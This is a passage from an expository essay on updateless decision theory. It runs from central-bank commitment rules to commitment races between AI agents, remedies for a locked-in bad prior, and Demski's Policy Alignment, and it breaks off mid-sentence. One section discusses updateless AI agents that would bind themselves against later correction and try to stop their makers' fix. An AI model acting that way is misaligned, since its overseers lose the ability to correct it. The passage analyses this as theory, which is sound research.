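The opening rule leaves out the previous output gap because nothing the bank does now can change the expectations people formed before it made its plan.

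A two-period version shows the difference. Let κ, λ and δ all equal one, and suppose everyone expects zero inflation after period 2. A cost shock of 5 hits in period 1, there is no shock in period 2, and the bank inherits an output gap of −2.5 from period 0.

| Approach | Period 1: inflation, gap | Period 2: inflation, gap | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose afresh each period | 2.5, −2.5 | 0, 0 | 12.5 |
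| Follow the best plan chosen today | 2, −2 | −1, −1 | 10 |
| Follow the later-period rule from the start | 0.5, −3 | −1.5, −1.5 | 13.75 |

Under the best plan chosen today, the bank promises falling prices and a mild slump in period 2. Keeping this promise adds 2 units of loss in period 2, but making it reduces the loss in period 1 from 12.5 to 8. By period 2 the bank has already had this benefit, so if it reconsidered, it would choose zero for both inflation and the gap. *What Is the Proper Perspective for Monetary Policy Optimality?* calls such a plan "strategically incoherent" because it gives the bank a reason in every period to abandon it.

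The last row shows Woodford's "timeless perspective", in which the bank uses the later-period rule from the start, as if it had committed to the rule long ago. In this example, the approach does worse than both alternatives, including no commitment at all.

The case for doing so rests on the earlier period. Suppose a cost shock of 6.5 caused the inherited slump. If firms had known then that the bank would follow the later-period rule, they would have expected inflation to be 1.5 points lower in period 1. Inflation in the earlier period would have been 2.5 per cent with a gap of −2.5, for a loss of 12.5. If they had known that the bank would make a fresh plan in period 1, the bank's best option would have been inflation of 3.25 per cent with a gap of −3.25, for a loss of about 21.1. Being a bank that follows the rule would therefore have reduced the earlier loss by 8.6, but it adds 3.75 to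 the loss now.

But a bank that adopts the rule only today can't get the earlier benefit, much like someone who decides to become updateless after the coin has landed tails. Woodford gives such a bank other reasons to adopt the rule. The rule is the same in every period, so it is easier to describe, and a bank that applies it whenever it reviews its policy won't treat each review as a new opening period.

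The later-period rule is also practical because it refers only to inflation and the output gap, whatever shocks have occurred. Woodford notes that policymakers know a great deal about their current situation but can't list in advance all the situations they might face, and this rule doesn't require them to. Under the rule, the logarithm of the price level plus (λ/κ)x stays constant, so the bank can target that sum instead. The two targets are equivalent if the bank always hits them, but the price-level target requires the bank to make up for any miss later. Woodford cites research in which the price-level target does much less harm than the original rule when the bank starts with a mistaken model of the economy, because firms expect the bank to correct its errors.

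### Does another rule do better on average?

Several economists accept that a bank should follow one rule in every period but think Woodford chose the wrong one. McCallum and Nelson (2000), in *Timeless Perspectives vs. Discretionary Monetary Policy In Forward-Looking Models*, had found that the timeless rule did at least as well on average as choosing afresh in every case they examined. Blake (2001), in *A Timeless Perspective on Optimality in Forward-Looking Rational Expectations Models*, showed that this isn't always so, and derived a rule that does better on average. For the model above, this rule is

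π = −(λ/κ)(x − δ × previous x)

The alternative rule gives slightly less weight to the past than Woodford's. Woodford's rule is ideal for every period except the first, when it makes the bank honor a promise it never made. The alternative does a little worse in later periods and a little better in the first. Jensen and McCallum (2010), in *Optimal Continuation versus the Timeless Perspective in Monetary Policy*, argue that a bank can get better average results and still have a rule it would continue to follow, which was the attraction of the timeless perspective.

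The alternative is usually only a small improvement on Woodford's rule. Suppose κ and λ again equal one, but the model runs forever, δ is 0.9, and the cost shocks are independent with a variance of one. The average loss per period is 0.500 if the bank chooses afresh each period, 0.404 under Woodford's rule and 0.403 under the alternative. The two rules become identical as δ approaches one, and Woodford points out that a realistic δ is very close to one.

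Woodford's more interesting reply is about what the critics mean by "on average". They judge a rule by averaging over all the output gaps the bank might have inherited if the rule had been in force for a long time, rather than by the gap it actually inherits. Woodford compares this to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own position. If the bank used the actual gap, the best weight on the past would depend on that gap, so a bank that reviewed its rule later would change it.

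The timeless rule also comes out best from an imaginary starting point, an inherited gap of zero. Both sides therefore ask the bank to ignore something it knows, and they disagree about what it should assume instead. Woodford objects that the critics use a different imaginary past for each rule, so a rule might win only because its past was more favourable. This is a fair complaint, but it doesn't show that zero is the right starting point. Choosing a standpoint for an updateless agent poses the same difficulty, because there are many ways to leave out some of what the agent knows.

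### Where the analogy with an updateless agent holds

A bank that follows the timeless rule reasons much like an updateless agent. It evaluates a complete rule, including the effect of people expecting it to follow that rule, and still follows the rule after that effect is over. It does this even if it never promised to, just as an updateless agent pays Omega without having signed a contract.

However, the bank's gain is easier to believe in than Omega's prize. If the bank has followed the rule for years, it has had lower inflation in the same history in which the rule now leaves it worse off. The agent that pays Omega after tails gains only in a branch that didn't happen. The bank is more like the agent with two transparent boxes, which usually gets the million.

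The analogy doesn't extend to the prior, because the planner in all of these models uses the same probabilities from beginning to end and never comes to think they were wrong. The saver's two selves agree about the distribution of needs. The central bank and the public both know how the economy works and how likely each shock is, and they later learn only which of the expected possibilities has occurred. The saver is tempted to abandon the plan because the later self cares less about the future, and the bank is tempted because the expectations it wanted to influence are already fixed.

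The models therefore can't be used to choose a prior, but they do show the harm a bad one might do. For example, the saver with a β of 0.8 expected needs between 0.5 and 1.5 and set a minimum saving of $444. If the right range was 1 to 2, the best minimum would have been $375, so the saver has locked away $69 too much. The later self may know this, but an outsider can't distinguish an honest report that the rule rests on a mistake from an excuse to spend.

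The updateless agent's case also differs in what a rule can depend on. The saver needs a minimum, and the bank a cap, only because no outsider can see θ or s. An updateless agent doesn't have to prove its observations to anyone, so its policy can be "spend $444 if θ is 0.8 and $545 if θ is 1.2", without a minimum. This literature therefore doesn't show that an ideal updateless agent should leave some decisions to its later judgement.

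The results are more relevant to an agent that can't write a complete policy, or to people designing such an agent. They may have to leave some choices to a later stage that knows more but isn't fully trusted. The models suggest letting that stage choose freely within limits, and tightening the limits when its expected bias is large compared with the range of things it might learn. That is sensible if one can estimate the bias. But when an agent's later beliefs differ from its prior, it is hard to tell how much of the difference is bias and how much is improvement, and the models assume that the earlier stage is right.

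Woodford comes closest to the problem of a faulty prior when discussing a central bank that learns its model of the economy is wrong. It would be absurd for the bank to keep to a plan based on a model it no longer believes. But new data always alter its estimates a little, so if it may make a new plan whenever its model changes, it will have an excuse to do so in every period. People would foresee the burst of inflation at the start of each new plan, and the bank would lose the benefit of commitment.

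Woodford proposes that the bank adopt a new rule when its model changes, but choose the rule it would have wanted to be committed to all along if it had always had the new model. This is close to what Macé and colleagues recommend to Alice, the player in the game of Chicken who has just thought of the crazy predictor. It works for the bank because the public has no reason to expect a revised rule to be looser or tighter than the old one. Alice doesn't have this advantage, because the predictor can foresee which way her revision will go.

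## Do rival agents push commitment earlier than is wise?

Woodford's central bank can take its time choosing a rule because no rival is trying to commit first. But in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argues that agents that bargain with other agents have a reason to commit as soon as possible, and so may commit before they have thought enough to do it well.

The argument concerns agents that choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone it expects to give in, and will give in to credible threats unless it cares enough about its reputation. Kokotajlo calls these agents bullies and cowards. When two of them meet, the one that commits first can largely control what the other does. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so these agents also have a reason to do it early.

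### Chicken with two priors

In Chicken, a driver can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. Suppose each of two agents either commits to driving straight or keeps its options open and ends up yielding. The table gives their payoffs, with the row agent's first.

| | Other yields | Other commits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent yields | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Agent commits | 4, 1 | −10, −10 |

Let p be the agent's prior probability that the other has not committed and will yield. Committing is worth 4p − 10(1−p), or 14p − 10. Yielding is worth 3p + (1−p), or 2p + 1. Committing is therefore better when p is above 11/12, or about 0.917.

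If p is 0.95, committing is worth 3.3 and yielding 2.9, so two agents that both start with this prior will both commit and get −10 each. If p is 0.9, committing is worth 2.6 and yielding 2.8, so two such agents will yield and get 3 each. A prior five percentage points higher at the moment of commitment therefore leaves each agent 13 units worse off. Even if the agents that committed learn the truth about each other a second later, they can't use it.

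Both agents with a p of 0.95 were wrong about their opponent. An agent that knew the other reasoned exactly as it did would realise that p could not be 0.95. Agents with accurate beliefs about each other could each commit with a probability of one twelfth, and neither would gain by changing that probability. They would crash once in 144 games and average about 2.83, not much worse than 3. But an agent has to think about its opponent to form accurate beliefs, and the race to commit first discourages this.

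### When thinking counts as learning

The agent might seem to do best by finding out what its opponent will do and then responding. If p is 0.95, it would commit against the 95 per cent of opponents who yield and yield to the 5 per cent who have committed, for an expected payoff of 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 1 = 3.85.

However, some opponents may be watching. Suppose that a fraction r of all opponents will yield to an agent that has already committed, but will commit themselves if they see that the agent plans to look first. Looking first is then worth

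4(0.95 − r) + r + 0.05 = 3.85 − 3r

which is less than the 3.3 from committing blindly if r is above about 0.18.

What matters here is the order in which agents learn about each other, not the order of events on a clock. Kokotajlo describes each agent as learning about the others on its own timeline and giving way to whatever commitments it has learned about so far. An agent can learn about the others without observing anything. In the 2024 post on updatelessness, Soto points out that guessing what an opponent might do is a very rough way of simulating it, and that even the basic incentives of the game provide some information. An agent that privately works out that its opponent is probably stubborn has much the same reason to yield as one that sees its opponent throw the steering wheel out of the window. An opponent that can foresee this conclusion can exploit it.

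The agent would therefore like to decide whether to commit before it thinks about its opponents. That decision depends on p and r, and the agent can't improve its estimates of these without thinking about its opponents, so it has to use the estimates it already has. But the thinking that produced those estimates carried the same risk, so the agent had a reason to commit before doing that too. Repeating this argument leads to what Demski has called "a race to make the most uninformed decision", in which the agent commits from a prior so early that p and r could be almost anything.

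Kokotajlo expects agents to weigh the pressure to commit against their reasons to wait, and claims only that the pressure makes them commit much sooner than would otherwise be best. Agents would be better off as a group if they all learned more first, but each benefits individually from committing a little earlier. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first heard of the idea, and was later glad that the resolution wasn't binding.

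### Do updateless agents need to race?

Several people replied that an updateless agent has no reason to join the race, since it can learn that its opponent has committed and still not yield. But as Soto told Yudkowsky, the agent must still decide in advance whether its action will depend on what it learns. Here it must choose between driving straight whatever happens, worth 3.3, and driving straight unless the other has committed, worth 3.85 − 3r. That choice still depends on an early estimate of r.

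In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) considers two updateless agents that each refuse to let their demands depend on the other's. They are in effect back to playing Chicken simultaneously, and each has more reason to dare the more probability its prior gives to the other swerving. Their priors may differ. DiGiovanni accepts that a suitable form of updatelessness would prevent cruder mistakes, such as fighting because one side hadn't thought of a particular compromise.

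Gibbard (1992) described a similar error decades earlier. *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies* discusses a rule that tells each player to act as if it moved first and the other would respond. If two drivers both follow this rule in Chicken, they crash. A driver may reasonably think "if I am going to drive straight, the other expects it", but it doesn't follow that the other would expect whichever choice the driver made. Gibbard compares this to someone good at arithmetic who is owed $58 and $67. They can be confident that whatever total they arrive at will be correct, but they can't make the total $130 by writing that down.

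Two agents can't always respond to each other. Gibbard imagines two robots that can read each other's programs and play a jumping game. One wins if they land on the same foot, and the other wins if they land on different feet. If each could predict the other in time, the feet would have to both match and differ. So at least one robot must fail to predict the other, even though it can read the other's whole program.

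### Making aggression unprofitable

An agent could instead resist aggression just often enough to make it unprofitable. In Yudkowsky's example, two players divide $10 and get nothing if they disagree. A player who thinks $5 is fair can accept a demand for $6 with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the other player can expect slightly less than the $5 it could have had by proposing an even split.

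The same method works in the game of Chicken above. If the agent drives straight against a committed opponent with probability s, the opponent gets 4(1−s) − 10s on average. When s is above 1/14, this is less than the 3 it would get if both yielded, so an opponent that foresees this has no reason to commit. If the opponent has committed anyway, setting s just above 1/14 lowers the agent's expected payoff from 1 to about 0.21.

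This is a good policy against opponents that work out the agent's policy before choosing their own. DiGiovanni asks why anyone should be confident that opponents will do this. The agent does not let its policy depend on its opponent's, because it doesn't want to be exploitable, and the opponent may reason the same way. Soto adds that an opponent could use the same method to punish anyone whose idea of fairness is too far from its own.

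Two agents may also fight because both are trying to be fair. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that bind themselves to punish bullying but define it differently. One objects to demands above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. Suppose they have 100 units to divide, and one of them can use no more than 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives about 67 to the agent that can use all 100 and 33 to the other. If each adopts the solution that favours it, they demand about 117 units in total, and each regards the other as a bully.

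Yudkowsky later agreed that there was a basic structural problem here and said the proposal described properties a solution should have without showing how to derive one.

### Would more capable agents coordinate?

DiGiovanni expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, partly because more agents will accept a fair demand than an aggressive one. But DiGiovanni doubts that nearly all of them would settle on the same policy. Two agents may share a decision theory and still model a problem differently or rely on different evidence about each other. There may be no single best way to bargain, since how well a method works depends on which agents it is used with. Agents may also have to make important commitments before they become very capable.

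*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (April 2025) is a more optimistic reply. It argues that agents, including ASI (artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people), face little real time pressure. An agent can refuse to simulate its opponent until it has chosen its own commitment, and can think for a long time before then. The post also proposes a way to limit the damage if two commitments conflict. Suppose two agents each demand 51 per cent of a pie. Each destroys any part of the other's share above 49 per cent, plus another half a point of that share for every point by which its own falls short of 51. Both end up with 47 per cent, so a small overlap in demands does little harm.

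Both agents lose heavily when their demands overlap by a large amount. If both demand d per cent under the same kind of rule, each is left with 200 − 3d per cent. When each demands 60 per cent, each keeps only 20 per cent, and when each demands two thirds, they keep nothing. The author expects superintelligent agents to guess each other's demands well enough to avoid large overlaps.

Within days, however, the author found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. An agent could gain by adding an exception to its commitment and yielding to any opponent that made an unbreakable demand before learning of the exception. According to the post's reasoning, the exception doesn't encourage such demands, because the opponents who make them don't know about it. But it still rewards those opponents, so committing blindly may be a winning strategy after all.

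The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, still treated the problem as open in an April 2026 research agenda. In the agenda's example, two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of a resource, but each can verify the other's commitment only after a delay. Both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has committed.

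The agenda's main remedy is the safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that makes all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. For example, agents whose demands conflict could agree to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Suppose that in Chicken this raises each agent's payoff from −10 to 0 when both commit. Two agents with a p of 0.95 would still both commit, but they would lose much less.

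Such an arrangement could also encourage aggression. If the agents take the new payoff into account, committing is worth 4p, and the threshold for committing falls from 11/12 to 1/2. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore looks for arrangements under which an agent makes the same demands it would make if the other side refused to take part. It thinks AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that a hasty commitment could rule them out first.

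Soto is less hopeful that agents will converge on their own, and informally puts the chance that most superintelligences will adopt the same clearly specified level of updatelessness below 50 per cent. Soto's reason is that the value of a commitment depends on how other agents think, and as an agent learns more game theory, so do the agents it deals with.

### Which agents survive?

If agents don't reason their way to the same policy, competition might not remove those that commit too early. In the game above, committing does better than yielding when fewer than one agent in twelve commits, and worse when more do. If agents met at random and the more successful types spread, the population would tend towards a mixture with one committed agent in twelve, so neither type would die out.

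Soto suspects that updating agents might last longer than updateless agents, and compares the latter to gamblers who stake everything on their beliefs. Suppose a gambler can bet repeatedly at even odds with a 60 per cent chance of winning. Staking everything each time maximises expected wealth, which grows about sixfold over ten bets, but leaves only a 0.6 per cent chance of having any money left. Kelly bettors stake the fraction of their money, here 20 per cent, that makes it grow fastest in the long run. They never lose everything, and after six wins and four losses they are 22 per cent ahead.

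Something similar can happen in Chicken. If 5 per cent of opponents have committed, an agent that always commits averages 3.3 units per game and one that always yields averages 2.9. But if a crash destroys the agent, the committing agent can expect to earn only about 66 units in its lifetime, and the yielding agent passes that total after 23 games.

The comparison shows that agents with the highest expected winnings may seldom survive if they keep taking risks that could ruin them, but it doesn't show that the survivors must be updating agents. The gambler goes broke because it maximises expected winnings, which an updateless agent need not do. An updateless agent that cared about the logarithm of its wealth would choose the Kelly bettor's stakes as its policy, and one that expected many games of Chicken would count a fatal crash as the loss of all the later games. An updateless agent is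 in more danger if its prior greatly underestimates how many opponents have committed, since its first crash may be fatal.

Soto also gives a reason to expect the opposite result. Updating agents may lose most of their resources because other agents exploit them. An agent known to yield gets 1 unit per game while its opponents get 4. But DiGiovanni points out that an updating agent can commit too if it sees such a situation coming, so success through commitment needn't favour agents that are updateless in general.

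Survival is also a poor test of a policy whose benefits lie in other branches. If Omega's coin lands tails, agents who pay end up $100 poorer than those who refuse, so selection in that branch would favour refusing, whatever probability the prior gave to heads. Soto doesn't claim to know which agents would win out, in AI training or in later conflicts between AI systems, and thinks the answer may depend on accidents of their history.

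## Can mistakes in an early prior be corrected later?

Competition may not eliminate agents with bad priors, so an agent that committed early needs some other way to correct its mistakes. Evidence alone isn't enough, because an updateless agent can keep acting on its prior despite overwhelming evidence that the prior is wrong. We call this state lock-in. Several researchers have proposed remedies, but all of them give up some of the benefits of updatelessness.

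### What can go wrong in a prior

An agent may give the wrong weights to branches it has thought of. Possible examples are Ben's probability of 0.005 for heads and equal weights for Earth and Lizard World, the imaginary place whose inhabitants reward agents for updating. These mistakes do little harm to an updating agent, which ignores any branch it knows it isn't in.

The prior may also leave out a possibility, either because the agent gave it a probability of zero or because the agent never conceived of it. Conditioning can't raise a probability from zero, so updating agents can also be unable to correct this mistake. Macé and colleagues point out that if the updateless agent learns of a rule that makes its planned act impossible, the plan no longer tells it what to do.

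Finally, the agent may have derived its prior from a principle that it later rejects. Suppose it gave equal probability to every hypothesis on a list. If the list contains "Earth" and "Lizard World", Lizard World gets a probability of one half. If the list splits Earth into "Earth with a fair coin" and "Earth with a loaded coin", Lizard World gets one third. The agent can notice by thinking alone that the probability depends on how it divides the hypotheses.

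Some mistakes in an early prior can be corrected later. In a version of counterfactual mugging from Demski and colleagues, Omega asks the agent for $10 if a coin lands tails and may pay it $100 if the coin lands heads. The coin may have any bias, with all biases equally likely, and Omega first shows the agent some demonstration tosses. If there are ten and all land tails, the agent puts the chance of tails on the next toss at 11/12. Paying is worthwhile only if that chance is below 10/11. If Omega bases its payment on what the agent would do after these same ten tosses, the best policy is to refuse. But if Omega averages over what the agent would have done after all the demonstrations it might have seen, the best policy is to pay whatever the demonstrations show. The agent can use the evidence in the first case because Omega holds it fixed whether the coin lands heads or tails.

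### A standpoint that lags behind the evidence

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes a condition called Eventual Learning. Let Pₜ be the beliefs the agent would have at time t if it had updated on everything so far. At time t, the agent chooses its policy using the older beliefs P_f(t), where f(t) can be far behind t but must grow without limit. So the agent eventually updates on every observation, though perhaps long after making it.

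Suppose the lag is 52 weeks, and the agent uses its original prior for the first year. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, the agent always pays, because nothing it knew a year ago reveals how this week's coin landed. It can still learn that Omega is reliable from records that are at least a year old. If Omega instead keeps using the same toss, as in the weekly mugging, the agent pays for a year and then stops.

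The table shows the effect of stopping if the agent uses a weekly discount factor of 0.99. Paying $100 a week forever then has a present cost of $100/(1 − 0.99), or $10,000.

| | Pay for ever | Pay for 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Cost if the coin landed tails | $10,000 | $4,070 |
| Gain if the coin landed heads | $1,000,000 | $407,000 |
| Expected value if heads deserved 0.5 | $495,000 | $201,500 |
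| Expected value if heads deserved 0.005 | −$4,950 | −$2,015 |

Stopping after a year cuts the cost on tails by 59 per cent, but it cuts the gain on heads equally, because Omega pays only for weeks in which the agent would have paid. Stopping loses about $293,500 if the right probability was 0.5, and saves about $2,900 if it was 0.005. An agent that considered only these two possibilities should stop only if it was more than 99 per cent sure that 0.5 was wrong, but under Eventual Learning it stops even if it has no doubts about 0.5.

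The lag also makes the agent refuse some requests that it should accept according to its original prior. If Omega tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and waits 53 weeks before asking for money, the agent will have updated on the toss by then. A longer lag would avoid this, but it would also preserve mistakes for longer. Demski's definition doesn't determine the lag, and even an agent with no lag satisfies it. Eventual Learning also doesn't help with possibilities that the prior left out, because it relies on conditioning. Demski presents Eventual Learning mainly to show what classic updatelessness lacks, and doesn't necessarily endorse it as a requirement of rationality.

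### Keeping the decision rule and restricting the prior

Demski's other condition, Learning-UDT, requires that for every n there is a time after which all the agent's decisions are best according to Pₙ. P₀ is the original prior, so the agent must eventually do what a classic updateless agent would do. Its decisions must also eventually be best according to its later, better-informed beliefs, which is possible only if the same decisions come to be best under both the original prior and those later beliefs.

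In the weekly mugging, paying every week is best according to P₀, but never paying is best according to the agent's beliefs after it sees tails. A classic updateless agent can satisfy Learning-UDT only if its prior limits how much its actions can affect other branches.

For example, let qₜ be the prior probability that Omega's payment in week t on heads really depends on what the agent does in week t on tails. Paying in that week is worthwhile if

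qₜ × $10,000 > $100

or if qₜ is above 0.01. Suppose the agent expects at most one such week in its whole life, so that the qₜ add up to no more than one. Fewer than 100 of them can then be above 0.01. The agent pays in those weeks and otherwise refuses, as an updating agent would. Diffractor takes a similar approach in *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, where an agent that thinks such influence is rare has a "limited budget" for acting on it.

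But Omega might really come back every week forever. The critic in Demski's dialogue says that anyone who puts such a limit in the prior must explain why reality has the same limit, or else is advising people to be delusional. Demski concedes that the weekly mugging is possible, but compares the limit to a common assumption in learning theory, that the world contains no fatal traps. Nobody believes this assumption, but it is hard to study learning without it, because an agent that might die from exploring may be right not to explore. The comparison gives a good reason to study agents with limited priors, but little reason to build one.

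Demski also suggests that the limit might hold automatically, because an agent with limited computing power can believe in only finitely many links between branches at a time. But one general belief, such as "Omega will return every week", covers infinitely many weeks. Demski leaves open whether any prior can be broad enough to learn about problems like counterfactual mugging and still satisfy Learning-UDT.

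### Revising for new ideas but not for new evidence

Open-minded updatelessness, which Macé and colleagues introduced in 2023, lets the agent replace its prior, but only for certain reasons. When the agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it works out what prior it should have started with if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now. It then follows whichever policy consistent with its past actions is best under that prior. It does not condition on the observation that made it aware of the possibility.

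This matters for Alice, the player in the game of Chicken who has only just thought of a crazy predictor that always dares. Her best policy is still to dare every time, unless she should give that type a prior probability above 0.1. Suppose she settles on 0.05 and keeps daring. An ordinary predictor would have foreseen this and swerved, so if the predictor has dared, it must be crazy. Alice can work this out, but she still dares and crashes, because she has revised her prior without updating on what she saw.

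An open-minded agent also keeps paying in the weekly mugging, since it always knew the coin could land tails. A lifetime without lizards wouldn't lower the weight it gives to Lizard World, but rethinking how to set priors might. Macé and colleagues leave the details of such rethinking to future work. Their approach therefore deals directly with missing possibilities and rejected principles, but helps with wrong weights only when the agent can trace them to one of these.

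The agent also needs a rule for setting the new prior. One proposal, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the ratios between the old probabilities. If the agent gave heads and tails 0.5 each and then decides that the coin has a 0.02 chance of landing on its edge, heads and tails get 0.49 each. Macé and colleagues cite the objection that a new possibility may be relevant to the old ones. An agent that thinks for the first time of coins loaded towards tails should lower the probability of heads relative to tails. An updateless agent's decision to pay Omega depends on that ratio, so always preserving it would leave some of the most harmful mistakes uncorrected.

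An ordinary predictor can exploit Alice's open-mindedness, so Macé and colleagues also consider an agent that refuses to revise its prior when doing so would make it exploitable. Alice would then always dare, no matter how likely she now thought a crazy predictor was. They show that an agent can't always both avoid exploitation and do what is best by its revised prior, and they choose the latter.

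Kokotajlo objected in a comment that this leaves the commitment race in place, since agents could act unexpectedly to change one another's priors. One of the post's authors replied that opponents gain only by making the agent aware of things it would have wanted to consider from the start. That may reassure the agent, but it gives its opponents no reason to stop trying to change its prior.

### Bargaining between hypotheses

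Another approach limits how much the agent will sacrifice for any one branch. In Demski's example, an agent has $500, and Omega will ask for $100 five times based on one coin toss. The agent chooses the number of payments that maximizes the product of its final wealth in the two branches, rather than their weighted average.

| Times the agent pays | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Product (millions) |
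|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 0.25 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4.20 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6.15 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6.10 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4.05 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The best choice under the Nash bargaining solution is to pay twice, if we treat each branch as having a representative who negotiates for it. The solution measures each side's gain from what it would have without an agreement, which Demski assumes is nothing. A more natural fallback is for the agent to refuse every time, which leaves $500 in both branches. The tails branch then loses money with every payment, so its representative would never agree to one, and the agent never pays.

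*Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) develops this into a full proposal. It divides the prior into hypotheses and uses the policy of an updating agent, π₀, as the fallback. The agent then chooses the policy π that maximises

∏ᵢ [Vᵢ(π) − Vᵢ(π₀)]

where Vᵢ(π) is the expected utility of π if hypothesis i is true, and ∏ means that the agent multiplies the gains for all the hypotheses. It must also rule out policies that do worse than π₀ under any hypothesis, because, as a commenter noticed, two losses multiply to a positive number. Demski points out that the chosen policy also maximises expected utility by some prior. This is a "fair" prior, which may differ from the "honest" one the agent started with.

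Demski illustrates the proposal with an AI whose makers are equally likely to value puppies or rainbows. The AI can soon find out which. A universe full of rainbows is worth 100 to makers who value rainbows, and a universe full of puppies is worth 90 to makers who value puppies. Suppose the makers also care just as much about what the AI would do in the other branch. Making rainbows in both branches is then worth 0.5 × 200 = 100, while giving the makers what they value in each branch is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95. A classic updateless AI therefore makes rainbows even after learning that its makers want puppies. An AI that follows the bargaining rule gives them puppies, because making rainbows everywhere would be worse than the fallback under the puppy hypothesis.

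A commenter thought rainbows were the right answer here, since makers who care equally about both branches should want whatever takes fewer resources to produce. Demski replied that the makers have true values, even if they don't know them, and that the bargaining rule protects those values whichever they turn out to be. The commenter is right if the equal probabilities represent how much the makers care about each outcome, but if they represent ignorance about a definite fact, it is reasonable for the makers to want a guarantee.

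The guarantee would stop the beings in *Policy Alignment* from persuading an AI to give up everything on Earth, because the AI would then do worse than π₀ if the Earth hypothesis were true. It wouldn't help with Lizard World, where the lizards reward updating agents. π₀ already earns their full reward, and paying Omega would forfeit it. Under the bargaining rule, the agent would therefore refuse to pay, even if its prior gave Lizard World a probability of only one in a billion. A classic updateless agent with that prior would pay unless the lizards offered trillions of dollars.

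Demski recognises a related problem. If two hypotheses rank policies in exactly opposite orders, no policy can be better than the fallback under both, so the product is never positive. A very broad prior will contain many such pairs. One idea is to require a policy to be better than the fallback only under a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, but somebody would have to decide which hypotheses may be left out.

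The results also depend on how the agent divides up its prior. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, the agent refuses to pay Omega because paying makes it worse off under tails. If one hypothesis covers both outcomes, the agent pays because paying gains $4,950 on average. In *Coherent Care*, Demski suggests dividing worlds according to what the agent is unsure whether to care about.

### Would the earlier agent allow the correction?

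An agent with a 52-week lag can foresee that it will stop paying in the weekly mugging. By its original prior, stopping loses about $293,500, so it has a strong reason to bind itself to keep paying. If it can do this in the first week, the correction never happens. If it can't, it will later ignore a reason to pay that was good by its original prior. This dilemma is the main objection to any remedy that changes the agent's standpoint.

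Demski replied in 2024, in part, that nobody had proved that updateless agents would not change their own decision rule. Demski and colleagues supplied such a proof in 2025. They assume that an agent's payoff depends only on how it ends up behaving, and not on whether it modified itself to behave that way. Under this assumption, any policy that involves self-modification has an equally good alternative that produces the same behaviour without it. An agent that compares complete policies therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself.

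The theorem strengthens the objection, since classic updateless agents are stable in a way that agents with a lag are not. But each policy's value in the theorem is calculated from the agent's own prior, so the theorem applies equally to an agent whose prior is badly wrong. Such an agent doesn't want to change, which is a large part of why lock-in is hard to escape. The same paper calls the early beliefs of an agent with limited computing power "terrible".

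Demski's more important reply is that a reason in the prior isn't necessarily a good reason. The critic in the dialogue answers that an agent has nothing better to go on, and cites work by Ben Levinstein suggesting that agents who judge beliefs by their usefulness for later decisions will rate their own beliefs highest. Demski points out that this result applies only to alternative beliefs the agent can write out in full. People often trust a better-informed colleague's beliefs, or their own future ones, without knowing what those beliefs will be. The critic suggests treating those later beliefs as one more observation a policy can respond to, but a small mind may be unable to represent everything a larger one could come to believe.

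This shows that an agent can have a reason to let its later self correct it, but not that every agent will have one. An agent whose prior gives no weight to its later judgement will still try to prevent the correction, so its maker would have to build the correction in and stop the agent from removing it.

Cole Wyeth argued in 2025, in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, that the underlying conflict is between consistency and learning. Bayesians require an agent's beliefs to be consistent with one another, because otherwise someone could sell it a set of bets that is certain to lose. They also require its new beliefs to be consistent with its old ones and the evidence. Wyeth thinks these demands are mostly safe, because agents with reasonable priors tend to agree eventually. Updatelessness also requires the agent's acts to be consistent with the commitments it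 would once have made. The agent can then no longer rely on evidence to protect it from a bad prior. Wyeth concludes that consistency can't be the highest standard of rationality.

Wyeth prefers an agent that uses everything it knows now to choose policies for the future. It would leave the $1,000 behind in a Newcomb problem it had foreseen, but would refuse to pay Omega if it first heard of the game after the coin had landed tails. Wyeth admits that this agent could have much the same problem as an updateless one if it can modify itself from birth, because it might commit itself to policies when it knows almost nothing. Wyeth answers that it is unsafe to let a newborn agent modify itself. That seems sensible, but the maker then has to decide when the agent knows enough to be allowed to.

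Soto, commenting on Demski's post, doubts that any general rule can separate safe updates from unsafe ones. Demski would let an agent update on which prior it endorses, but another agent could punish it for that as easily as for updating on a coin flip. Demski is willing to assume that no such punishing agent exists, and hopes for a compromise in which the agent pays Omega on some occasions but not others. Soto replies that on each occasion the agent still gives up either the benefit of learning or the benefit of commitment.

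They can both be right, since a compromise may be worth having even if it involves a loss every time. But an opponent who knows the agent's rule for updating can exploit it, for example by waiting 53 weeks before asking for money, or by daring to make Alice think of a crazy predictor. How much this matters depends on how common such opponents are. Soto would therefore rather study which updates are likely to be safe in our environment than look for a formula that works in every environment.

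## Whose beliefs should an AI system's updateless prior contain?

A bad prior is hard to correct later, so the makers of an updateless AI system have good reason to choose its prior carefully. In *Policy Alignment* (2018), Demski argues that an AI should rely on the beliefs of the people it serves rather than on the most accurate prior its makers can find. The argument is easiest to follow when the AI serves only one person.

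### Judging the AI by the person's probabilities

Suppose the person is perfectly rational and has a probability function P_H and a utility function U_H. Let e stand for everything the AI knows at some moment, and let R(e) = a be the statement that the AI does act a when it knows e. A policy-aligned AI picks the act that maximises

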